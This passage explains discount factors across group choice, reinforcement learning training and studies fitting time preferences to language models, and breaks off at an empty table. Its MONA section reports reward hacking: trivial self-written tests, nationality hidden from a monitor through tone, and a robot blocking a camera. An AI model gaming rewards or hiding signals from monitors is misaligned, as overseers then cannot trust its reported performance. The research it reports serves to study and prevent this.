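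If the agent keeps its plan, its one-step discount factor rises from 0.7 at step 0 to 0.84 at step 3. This rise doesn't change how the agent ranks plans, just as a switch in γ that is built in from the start doesn't. If the factor were still 0.7 at step 3, the agent would have gone back to equal weights and changed its ranking.

The shift to 15 and 85 percent is easy to justify if 0.5 and 0.9 are two estimates of the same survival probability. An agent that initially found them equally plausible should be about 85 percent confident in 0.9 after surviving three steps. If the two numbers are instead Ann's and Ben's tastes, nothing that happened in those three steps is a reason to favour Ben, and Ann has lost most of her influence only because time has passed.

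Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if members of a group discount differently, any method of combining their preferences must be time inconsistent unless it lets one person decide everything or sometimes rejects an option that would be better for some and worse for nobody. Voting doesn't help, since it can produce cycles in which a group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In their laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the participants who acted as social planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent. The abstract of *Collective Time Preferences*, also by Jackson and Yariv, applies the result to a single decision maker with several "personalities".

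Millner and Heal reply that this theorem uses too strong a definition of consistency. The definition requires both stationarity and time invariance, which rules out the shift in weight towards Ben that keeps the group's plans stable without making him a dictator. The same objection applies to experiments that use this definition, because a planner with shifting weights would count as inconsistent.

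Millner and Heal show that the shift in weights, which may seem unfair to Ann, depends on how we measure welfare. If we measure each person's welfare over a whole lifetime, with every reward discounted back to step 0, constant equal weights on these lifetime totals produce exactly the same choices as the shifting weights. On this reading, Ann has little influence over step 3 because rewards at step 3 were always a small part of what she wanted. We can't tell from her choices whether to measure her welfare this way or afresh from each moment, since both measures rank her future rewards the same way.

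Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, give the example of twins who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A time-consistent planner gives each twin half and never needs to return. Suppose another planner makes the same split but comes back ten years later, when Ada has spent far more of her share. If this planner applies her original weights afresh, she will want to divide what is left equally, taking money that Bertha has saved. This seems hard to defend, since both sisters knew what they were doing. Millner and Heal think such time invariance is more plausible as a description of decisions by successive generations, where different people choose each time.

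### Why the combined reward must depend on history

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar result for artificial agents. At each step, an agent can work or play. Playing earns 0.5, discounted at 0.5, and working earns 0.3, discounted at 0.9. The agent adds the two returns:

| Plan | Value at the start |
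|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. If the agent adds the returns afresh at each step, it faces the same choice every time and always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis shows that no fixed way of combining the objectives avoids this. The proof assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty and are dynamically consistent. It also assumes that options that are equally good under every objective are equally good under the combination. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum with constant weights, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant. To be dynamically consistent, the combination must have its own discount factor, γ_c.

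Suppose two plans differ only after the next action. Once that action is over, the first plan is better by D for objective 1, and the two are equally good for objective 2. Before the action, the first plan's advantage in the weighted sum is w₁γ₁D, since objective 1 discounts at γ₁. Under the combination's own discount factor, γ_c, the advantage is γ_c w₁D. These are equal only if γ_c = γ₁. The same argument for two plans that differ only for objective 2 gives γ_c = γ₂. So the combination is possible only if both objectives have the same discount factor.

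The agent can avoid this problem by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, as in Millner and Heal's rule. After one step, playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works from then on. The reward for playing therefore depends on what came before, even when the situation and action are the same. Pitis calls such a reward non-Markovian. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, not its whole history. But a reward function based only on the current situation and action leaves out those numbers.

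Consistency has a cost here too. It makes the first self's preferences decisive forever, and Pitis argues that people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes indefinitely. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, in which case the agent plays once every N steps. Another, which Pitis calls historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back towards current preferences at each step:

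new weight = η × (consistent weight) + (1 − η) × (current preference)

At η = 1 the agent acts on its initial preferences throughout, and at η = 0 it acts on whatever preferences it has at each step. Pitis tests intermediate values of η on a version of the example where the agent's preferences change over the first ten steps. By the end of the change, the agent values play only as an occasional break.

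| η | Best plan | Value by the first self's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first self loses almost nothing, because it gives very little weight to what happens after 50 steps. The agent's objective does change, since the later preferences eventually prevail, but it changes too slowly to disrupt any plan that matters much to the self that made it.

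## Discount factors as training settings

The agents described so far apply their discount weights at every decision, but most trained programs do not. A policy network, which is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action, usually contains no discount factor. γ is used only during training, where it sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards. If an engineer changes γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the settings file, the network's behaviour stays the same until someone trains it again. The same change could immediately affect a tree-search planner, which weighs future rewards at every decision.

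Many training methods learn a value network as well as a policy. The value network estimates the return from each situation, and the correct estimate depends on γ. For an agent that earns 1 at every step forever, it is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves the old estimate far too low. While further training corrects such errors, the policy may be best for neither value of γ.

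The evaluation discount factor γ_eval, by which designers judge a policy, can differ from the training discount factor γ, which the learning procedure uses. Designers who care about the total score at the end of a game have γ_eval = 1, even if they never write it down. The finished policy's choices may also show a time preference, which need not match either number.

### What a lower training discount factor can cost

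Suppose a program finds the policy that is best for γ, and its designers judge it by a higher γ_eval. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, limit how much value this can lose. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, then

loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))

The limit is R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the horizons are 100 and 20 steps, so the limit is 80. The highest possible return is 100.

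The proof compares a policy's scores under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95. Because rewards are never negative, the score at 0.99 is at least as high as the score at 0.95. The gap is largest for a policy that earns 1 at every step, which scores 100 at 0.99 and 20 at 0.95, so the gap never exceeds 80. The designers' favourite policy therefore scores at most 80 less at 0.95 than at 0.99. The trained policy scores at least as high as the favourite at 0.95, and its own score is no lower at 0.99. At 0.99, it therefore falls short of the favourite by at most 80.

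Actual losses can come close to this limit. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 on each of the first 14 steps and nothing afterwards, while option B gives nothing for 14 steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.95, A is worth 10.2 and B is worth 9.8, so training favours A. At γ_eval = 0.99, A is worth 13 and B is worth 87, so choosing A loses about 74. In other tasks, the same policy is best at both discount factors and the loss is zero.

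### Why a lower discount factor can give a better policy

Petrik and Scherrer (2008) found in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* that an artificially low γ can produce a better policy. Engineers had originally shortened the horizon mainly to save computation, and expected the policy to get worse. Petrik and Scherrer studied approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the values of situations when there are too many to calculate exactly. Lowering γ significantly improved performance on some problems, including the game Tetris. They show that the standard limits on approximation error, which can shrink when γ falls, are too loose to explain the improvement fully, and they derive tighter limits for tasks where rewards are rare, as in Tetris.

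Jiang and colleagues study a different source of error, a model of the environment that the program has estimated from data. Suppose it has seen n samples of what happens after each action in each state, and knows the rewards. Their full bound adds a second term to the one above. With probability at least 1 − ε, this term is at most

(2R_max/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A|N_γ/ε) / 2n)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N_γ is explained below. The first term shrinks as γ approaches γ_eval, while the second grows. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 divides the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 25, because errors in the model have fewer steps over which to accumulate. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the best γ rises with the amount of data.

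N_γ is the number of policies that are best in at least one environment with the given states, actions and rewards. At γ = 0 it is 1, if no state has two actions tied for the highest immediate reward. It never falls as γ rises, because an environment can be slowed down to offset a higher γ. If a policy is best in some environment at γ = 0.9, the same policy is best at γ = 0.99 in a version where the agent stays where it is 91 percent of the time, whatever it does, so that everything happens eleven times more slowly. With ten states and two actions, N_γ eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state. A higher γ therefore gives the program more policies to choose from, and more chances to overfit by picking one that looks good only because of accidents in the data.

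This count covers all environments together. The earlier examples, where a higher γ restores an earlier choice, hold the environment fixed, so they don't conflict with it.

The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.95, the bound falls below 100, the highest possible loss, only after thousands of samples per action in each state. In experiments, the effect appeared with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size with γ_eval = 0.99 and gave a planner between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. The best planning γ averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the number of sequences.

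They also tried choosing γ by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and testing each candidate on the rest. At every data size, this came close to the best fixed value they compared. A related pattern appeared in a tree-search program with an accurate simulator but limited time. Its best look-ahead grew with the number of continuations it could simulate.

### A lower discount factor as a penalty on high estimates

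Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that one common learning method gives the same result under two descriptions. In temporal-difference learning, a program repeatedly moves its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s'), the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Each update is proportional to

r + γV(s') − V(s)

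Multiplying this by γ_eval/γ gives

(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s') − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s)

The first three terms are an ordinary update at γ_eval, with all rewards scaled up slightly. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, and is equivalent to adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the learning objective, with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/2γ. If the engineer also adjusts the size of each update, the two versions produce the same sequence of estimates. For γ_eval = 0.99, λ is 0.02 when γ = 0.95 and 0.49 when γ = 0.5.

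Engineers use such penalties, known as regularisation, in many kinds of machine learning to keep a program from fitting noise. Nobody would call such a penalty a preference for early rewards, yet here it produces the same updates as a lower γ. This is good evidence that a training discount factor need not express such a preference.

The equivalence also suggests that a lower γ will help less when the data cover the states unevenly. The penalty acts on a state each time it appears in the data, so it does little for the estimates of rarely visited states, which are often the least reliable. In tests on a four-by-four grid, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce and covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly around the grid, so that a short sequence gave little information about the whole grid. A conventional penalty on the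 size of the program's parameters worked about as well in these tests, though the two methods sometimes differed in larger problems.

### Which tasks tolerate a short horizon

Random environments probably make short horizons look better than they usually are, because the effects of any one action fade quickly. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assume an accurate model and ask which features of a task limit the loss. One bound uses two of them. Let d be the largest share of probability that a change of action can move from some next states to others, and let κ be the largest difference in value between two states under the best policy for γ. Then

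loss ≤ dκ(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1 − d)))

If actions don't affect what happens next, d is 0 and even using γ = 0 causes no loss. If actions fully determine the next state, d is 1, and with κ at its highest possible value of 20, the limit on the loss from using 0.95 instead of 0.99 is again 80. With d = 0.1 and κ = 2, the limit falls to 7.3. A shop that recommends products can therefore safely ignore the future if today's recommendation has little effect on tomorrow's customers.

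In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) tighten this bound by counting only states where the two best policies differ. They also bound the loss from using an estimated model, which the 2016 analysis did not do. Their combined bound improves on the 2015 bound when the model is accurate enough.

They then tested what happens when an agent cannot observe the whole state. In 10,000 random environments with ten states each, they merged states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. As they did so, the discount factor beyond which the best policy stops changing tended to fall. With a single observation, an agent lost nothing by looking only at the next reward, because it could not base its actions on which state it was in.

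They also trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five values of γ from 0 to 0.98. With exact sensors, 0.98 worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no γ worked. The experiment covered one simple task, with ten trained programs for each setting, so it shows only that the effect can also occur outside tiny random environments.

A lower γ can also prevent a program from learning the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained programs to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm while it searched for a hidden string of bits. The number of steps varied widely between runs. A conventional γ below 1 consistently reduced performance. Removing discounting fixed the problem for DDQN, a method that learns the value of each action, but undiscounted returns were too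 variable for PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. So the right training γ can depend on the learning method, even when the task and the designers' aim are the same.

### Changing the discount factor during training

Because more data favours a longer horizon, it can make sense to start with a low γ and raise it. In 2018 OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. At about 7.5 actions a second, this raised the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Matches typically last around 45 minutes, and the aim throughout was to win them. Deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action, can also need fewer learning steps when γ rises gradually to its final value.

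An agent whose γ changes without warning mid-task may abandon a plan it has already started. Raising γ during training usually doesn't cause this problem for the designers, because they judge the finished network, which had already learned to act on the longer horizon before its final matches began.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver automated the adjustment of γ in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their program updates its policy using the current γ, then scores the new policy on fresh experience using a second, fixed discount factor. It then moves the first γ in the direction that would have improved that score. The fixed factor serves as γ_eval, a standard the program does not adjust. They tested the method on 57 Atari games. They also fed the current γ into the network as an input, an exception to the rule that a policy network contains no discount factor.

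### Shorter reasoning in language models

In the research on planning, a lower γ is a means to a better score at γ_eval. Designers may also use it to get something extra. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses it to shorten the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, since every token (a word or part of a word) costs time and money. The reward for a response with K reasoning tokens is

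γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting

The formatting reward is not discounted. γ is set as far below 1 as possible without reducing accuracy on the training problems. Training also limits how fast the model can change, because otherwise the model may learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
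|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

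All the tests use mathematics or science problems. Qwen2.5 14B, which took the same four tests as Phi-4, shortened its responses by 14 to 22 percent, and its accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +9.5 points. The AMC and AIME sets contain only a few dozen problems each, so their large gains may be partly due to chance. Equal accuracy is also less surprising because the researchers reported only settings that had kept accuracy in training. For a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

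At γ = 0.999 per token, 500 extra tokens multiply the reward for a correct answer by 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61. The extra tokens therefore raise the expected reward only if they multiply the success rate by at least 1.65. A model that answers a question correctly 5 percent of the time would need to reach 8.3 percent, and one at 50 percent would need to reach 82 percent. Above 61 percent, no improvement is large enough. At γ = 0.9999, the success rate needs to rise by only 5 percent of its current value, for example from 50 to 52.6 percent.

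Blackwell's theorem implies that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy never trades accuracy for brevity. The paper also proves that, in a finite set of policies, the best one at such a γ has the shortest successful responses among the most accurate policies. The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy, and it doesn't specify how close to 1 γ must be for a real model.

The researchers could have kept γ = 1 and subtracted a small penalty per token from the reward, which they treat as nearly equivalent to discounting. A designer could choose between the two for convenience, but they differ on wrong answers. Under discounting, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever its length, so a model that can't solve a problem gains nothing by giving up early. With a per-token penalty, giving up early would increase its reward.

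Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the automatic checker needed. It also sometimes dropped zeros from the end of long numbers, because the training reward unintentionally favored shorter ones.

### Optimising one step with far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) lower the training discount factor to 0 to prevent reward hacking, where a program earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps, such as tampering with a test now to score well on it later. A program trained only on the reward for its current step gets no credit for preparing such a hack.

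Training at γ = 0 would normally also remove useful planning. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) puts it back through the reward. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this judgement immediately. The agent then maximises

immediate reward + approval

If the overseer could state the exact long-run value of every action and give it as the reward, an agent with γ = 0 would choose the same actions as a far-sighted one. This is the limiting case of Pitis's construction, which accounts for future value in the reward instead of the discount factor. In practice, the overseer can approve only plans whose value it can foresee.

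Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested MONA in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also counted towards the choice of tests, so the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs passed them. MONA gave each step only its own reward. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on high-quality tests that the model had never seen.

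In the second environment, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. With identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English one with more doubt. Switching the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the same switch did not change its decisions.

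The third environment is a grid where a robot is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box fall in, so a robot that first blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the robot optimised. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box as intended, but with long horizons it blocked the camera. When they added errors to the approval, the robot needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors there was a range of horizons at which it completed the task without blocking the camera.

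These environments were designed to make hacking attractive, and the two that used language models lasted only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to write incorrect solutions so that training would have something to improve. Because both methods used the same rewards, the results are convincing evidence that the hack comes from crediting early steps with later rewards. They are much weaker evidence of how well MONA would work on long tasks.

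A further test shows that setting γ = 0 does not by itself make training short-sighted. The researchers passed a rewritten application to a frozen copy of a model and used the resulting loan decision as the approval, instead of asking an overseer how good the application looked. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to steer the frozen copy's decision. The optimisation still formally covered one step, but the reward for that step now included the outcome of the next one.

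MONA also has drawbacks. It almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training, and it gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake, and that an agent trained with MONA could hardly have learned. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about an action. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

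Training at γ = 0 doesn't guarantee a short-sighted policy either. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model may also have learned long-term aims in earlier training. MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks, but not the hacks a model learned elsewhere.

### When a new training discount factor produces a different aim

If designers change γ in training but still judge policies by the same γ_eval, their own objective has not changed. They may have a new objective if they would now accept results they used to reject. For example, researchers who lower γ to shorten reasoning only while accuracy holds are still putting accuracy first. If they lowered γ further and accepted a few more wrong answers in return for fewer tokens, γ would express a trade they want to make.

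Whether the policy pursues the designers' objective is a separate question, which can be tested by imagining better training at the same γ. In the earlier choice between A and B, with γ = 0.95 and γ_eval = 0.99, a learner with little data may pick either option, but one with unlimited data always picks A and incurs the loss of 74. Its policy then reliably pursues what training rewarded. In a task where the best policy is the same at both values, more data makes the loss disappear, and the lower γ was only an aid to learning. Most real tasks lie between these cases, so it makes sense to raise γ as data accumulate.

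Setting γ equal to γ_eval doesn't guarantee the right aim either. In the programming task, the training method that gave credit for later rewards produced trivial tests, while the one with γ = 0 produced better programs. The reward was flawed, and a longer horizon gave the model more ways to exploit it. A designer can therefore have good reason to train with a γ below γ_eval either when data is scarce or when the reward is in doubt.

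A policy can also keep behavior it learned in training on tasks where that behavior no longer helps. Users can't raise γ for a harder problem once a model has learned to reason briefly, so someone has to retrain it or use an earlier version. The reasoning experiments give only mild evidence of such harm. On Olympiad problems outside the training set, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for Phi-4 and 0.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B.

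## Telling changed discounting from changed rewards in an agent's choices

An observer usually sees only what an agent does, not its rewards or discount factor. Suppose a robot can deliver a small parcel after one step or a large one after five. It used to deliver the small one, and now it waits for the large one. If the parcels earn rewards of 1 and 2, a rise in γ from 0.8 to 0.9 would explain the change. A rise in the large parcel's reward from 2 to 3 would explain it equally well with γ still at 0.8, because 3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.98, which is more than 0.8. Smaller changes in both would also explain it, such as γ rising to 0.82 and the reward to 2.3.

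Watching the robot for longer in the same environment may not help us tell a changed γ from changed rewards, since a designer can choose new rewards that offset a new γ in every state.

### Choices that separate rewards from discounting

An observer could vary the extra wait and note when the robot gives up on the large parcel. If the large parcel is worth x times the small one, the robot accepts an extra wait of d steps as long as xγᵈ is more than 1, which means

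d < ln x / (−ln γ)

The longest acceptable wait therefore gives only the ratio of two unknown numbers. It is 6.6 steps both when x = 2 and γ = 0.9 and when x = 4.34 and γ = 0.8. Raising all rewards and discount weights to the same positive power never changes the ranking of single dated rewards, so these two robots can't be distinguished by any number of choices between single dated parcels.

Offering the same outcome at different times separates discounting from rewards, because the outcome's unknown reward cancels. Suppose the robot can deliver one small parcel now, or two small parcels, one after three steps and one after six. Whatever a small parcel is worth, the robot prefers the two when γ³ + γ⁶ is more than 1, which means γ is above 0.852. Varying the probability of the outcome also works. If the robot is indifferent between a small parcel for certain in four steps and a small parcel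 now with probability p, then p = γ⁴, which is 0.41 at γ = 0.8 and 0.66 at γ = 0.9. This method measures the weight of one delay at a time, so it doesn't assume exponential discounting.

An observer who can set up such choices before and after a change can see where the change lies:

| Choice | If only the rewards change | If only γ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two different outcomes at different times | May switch | May switch |
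| Two different outcomes at the same time | May switch | Stays the same |
| One outcome against itself at different times | Stays the same | May switch |

The first test assumes that a second parcel is worth as much as the first, and the second test assumes that the robot maximises expected reward. Neither test can distinguish a robot that is impatient from one that believes it may break down. To do that, the observer would have to change how dangerous the environment is.

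A second environment can also rule out rewards that happened to fit the agent's behaviour in the first. In the earlier example, adjusted rewards concealed a rise in γ from 0.2 to 0.9, but the two agents acted differently once A and C became unreachable. The same idea is used in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour. Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with studying how evidence from several environments narrows down the possible rewards. That study assumes exponential discounting. If each reward depends only on the current state and action, a misleading adjustment has to account for where each action leads, so it generally stops fitting when the observer changes where the actions lead.

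### Inferring γ when the rewards are known

If the observer already knows the rewards, γ is the only unknown. Suppose the parcels are known to earn 1 and 2. The robot waits d extra steps for the larger reward when γ is above 2^(−1/d):

| Extra wait | Lowest γ at which the robot waits |
|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.707 |
| 4 steps | 0.841 |
| 8 steps | 0.917 |
| 16 steps | 0.958 |
| 32 steps | 0.979 |

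A robot that waits 8 steps but not 16 has a γ between 0.917 and 0.958. If it later waits 16 steps but not 32, its γ is between 0.958 and 0.979, so γ has risen.

Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, do this for any finite environment. They assume that the observer knows the environment, the rewards and the agent's whole policy, and they look for every γ at which that policy is best. They rely on a result by Richard Smallwood, who showed that as γ rises, each best policy differs from the next in only one state. At the switch between them, both policies have the same value v in every state. Subtracting one policy's value equation from the other's leaves

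Δq + γ ΔP v = 0

Here Δq is the difference in expected immediate reward in the state where the policies differ, and ΔP is the difference in their probabilities of moving to each next state. In the paper's simplest example, an agent can receive either 0 now and 1 at every later step, or 1 now and 0 at every later step. The equation becomes −1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 0, so the agent's choice switches at γ = 1/2.

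The algorithm solves this equation for every policy that differs from the observed one in a single state, keeps the solutions at which the observed policy is best, and then tests a point between each neighbouring pair. With ten states and two actions, it considers only 10 of the 1,023 alternative policies.

The discount factors that explain the behaviour can fall in several separate ranges, such as γ below 0.5 or above 0.8 for the earlier agent that picks rewards of 0.4, 0 and 1 over rewards of 0, 1.3 and 0. If no discount factor explains the behaviour, either the observer is wrong about the rewards or the agent isn't following an optimal policy.

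Real agents make mistakes, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues extend the method to policies that are only nearly best. This can greatly widen the ranges. In the earlier environment with switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the two returns are so close that an observer who allows for errors of 1 percent learns nothing about where γ lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

The best choice against another player can depend on that player's γ. In a game from the paper, Max picks one of two branches, and Min then picks one of two payment plans. In the first branch, Min can pay Max 0 now and 1 at every later step, or pay 1 now and receive 1 at every later step. In the second branch, the later payments are 2 instead of 1. A short-sighted Min pays 0 now and has to pay Max at every later step, so Max should pick the second branch, where those payments are larger. A far-sighted Min pays 1 now to receive payments from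 Max later, so Max should pick the first branch, where they are smaller.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues contrast their method with one by Giwa and colleagues, which estimates the rewards and γ together by searching for the pair that makes the observed behaviour most likely. The search can stop at a pair that fits better than similar pairs but not best overall. Even a perfect search would find many pairs that fit equally well, unless the data include choices of the kinds described above.

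### What an inconsistent agent's behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate show that an agent's rewards can remain unclear even if the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts. They study agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value to the agent), where a higher β means fewer errors. An observer can learn more from such an agent than from one that never errs, because the frequency of its errors shows how much better one action is than another.

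The gym example shows what is still missing. Compare the original rewards of the naive, hyperbolic agent with a different set:

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| The benefit, one step after exercising | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

With the original rewards, buying a membership scores 1 at the start and exercising scores −1 after the purchase. With the alternative rewards, buying also scores 1, because the agent likes having a membership and plans to go home, and exercising again scores −1. All the scores match, so the two agents act alike, down to how often they make each mistake, even though the first wants to be fit but procrastinates and the second just likes having a membership.

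Now suppose each agent began to discount exponentially at γ = 0.9. Both would buy the membership, but only the agent with the original rewards would exercise, because exercising would be worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to it. The agent with the alternative rewards would go home. No one could have predicted which of these an agent would do from its earlier behaviour, however long they had observed it.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. The behaviour of a naive or sophisticated agent leaves one number undetermined for each state, which can be subtracted from the scores of all actions there. For any choice of these numbers, some reward function fits the behaviour. Their broadest theorem covers tasks of limited length in which there is at least one state that the agent can influence whether it reaches. Suppose two discount functions give the next step different weights relative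 to the present. Then, for any true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour as the true one under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second.

The theorem also covers two exponential discounters, so observing an agent at γ = 0.9 is not enough to predict what it would do at γ = 0.99. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer people's goals from their actions and then help them pursue those goals more patiently.

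The result concerns behaviour in one environment. Someone could tell the two gym agents apart by offering to sell them the benefit of exercise without the exercise. The first agent would pay up to 30 for it immediately, and the second would pay nothing. Skalse and Abate conclude that inferring rewards from behaviour is insufficient on its own. They leave open what happens if the observer also assumes the wrong discount function.

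### Discount rates fitted to language models

Language models make it practical to study these questions, because researchers can cheaply give them thousands of choices. The choices usually involve money, and researchers usually assume that the reward is proportional to the amount. They then treat the rewards as known when fitting the discount rate, so any error in that assumption distorts the fitted rate.

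Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. From the answers they estimated k in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), with t in days. A payment loses half its value after a delay of 1/k:

| Who answered | k | Delay that halves the value |
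|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin-dependent patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

The human figures come from a 1999 study by Kris Kirby and colleagues. By this measure the models are about five to eight times as patient as the control group.

A second method gave almost the opposite result for the same Qwen models. For each question, the researchers raised or lowered the later sum until the model's answer flipped, stopping at 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B's answer flipped on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, which makes it less patient than the control group. Qwen3-8B's answer flipped on only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

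Asking for written reasoning before each answer changed the results again. Qwen3-4B then flipped on only 10 questions. On the others, it often took the immediate sum however large the delayed one was. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, citing inflation as one reason. That choice implies a k above 2.7, about a thousand times the value from the questionnaire. A model playing a heroin user switched from "now" to "later" when the offer rose from $924 to $925, although its written reasons favoured the immediate sum both times.

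Giving the models a persona also changed the estimates unpredictably. The heroin persona raised k in the questionnaire by a factor of about 1.6 for both Qwen models. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing as the same persona, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

If a model had a stable discount rate, both methods should have found roughly the same rate. A different reward function for money would not explain the difference, since the model's reward function should be the same whichever way the researchers ask. A before-and-after comparison that used a different method each time could therefore show a large change in patience even if the model had not changed.

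### A test with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline for receiving the money. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years, and only some prompts gave a deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month payment can arrive in time, so it is the right choice whatever the agent's discount factor. The researchers gave each of 30 models 960 prompts, varying the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the scenario.

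The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the ten-year payment:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
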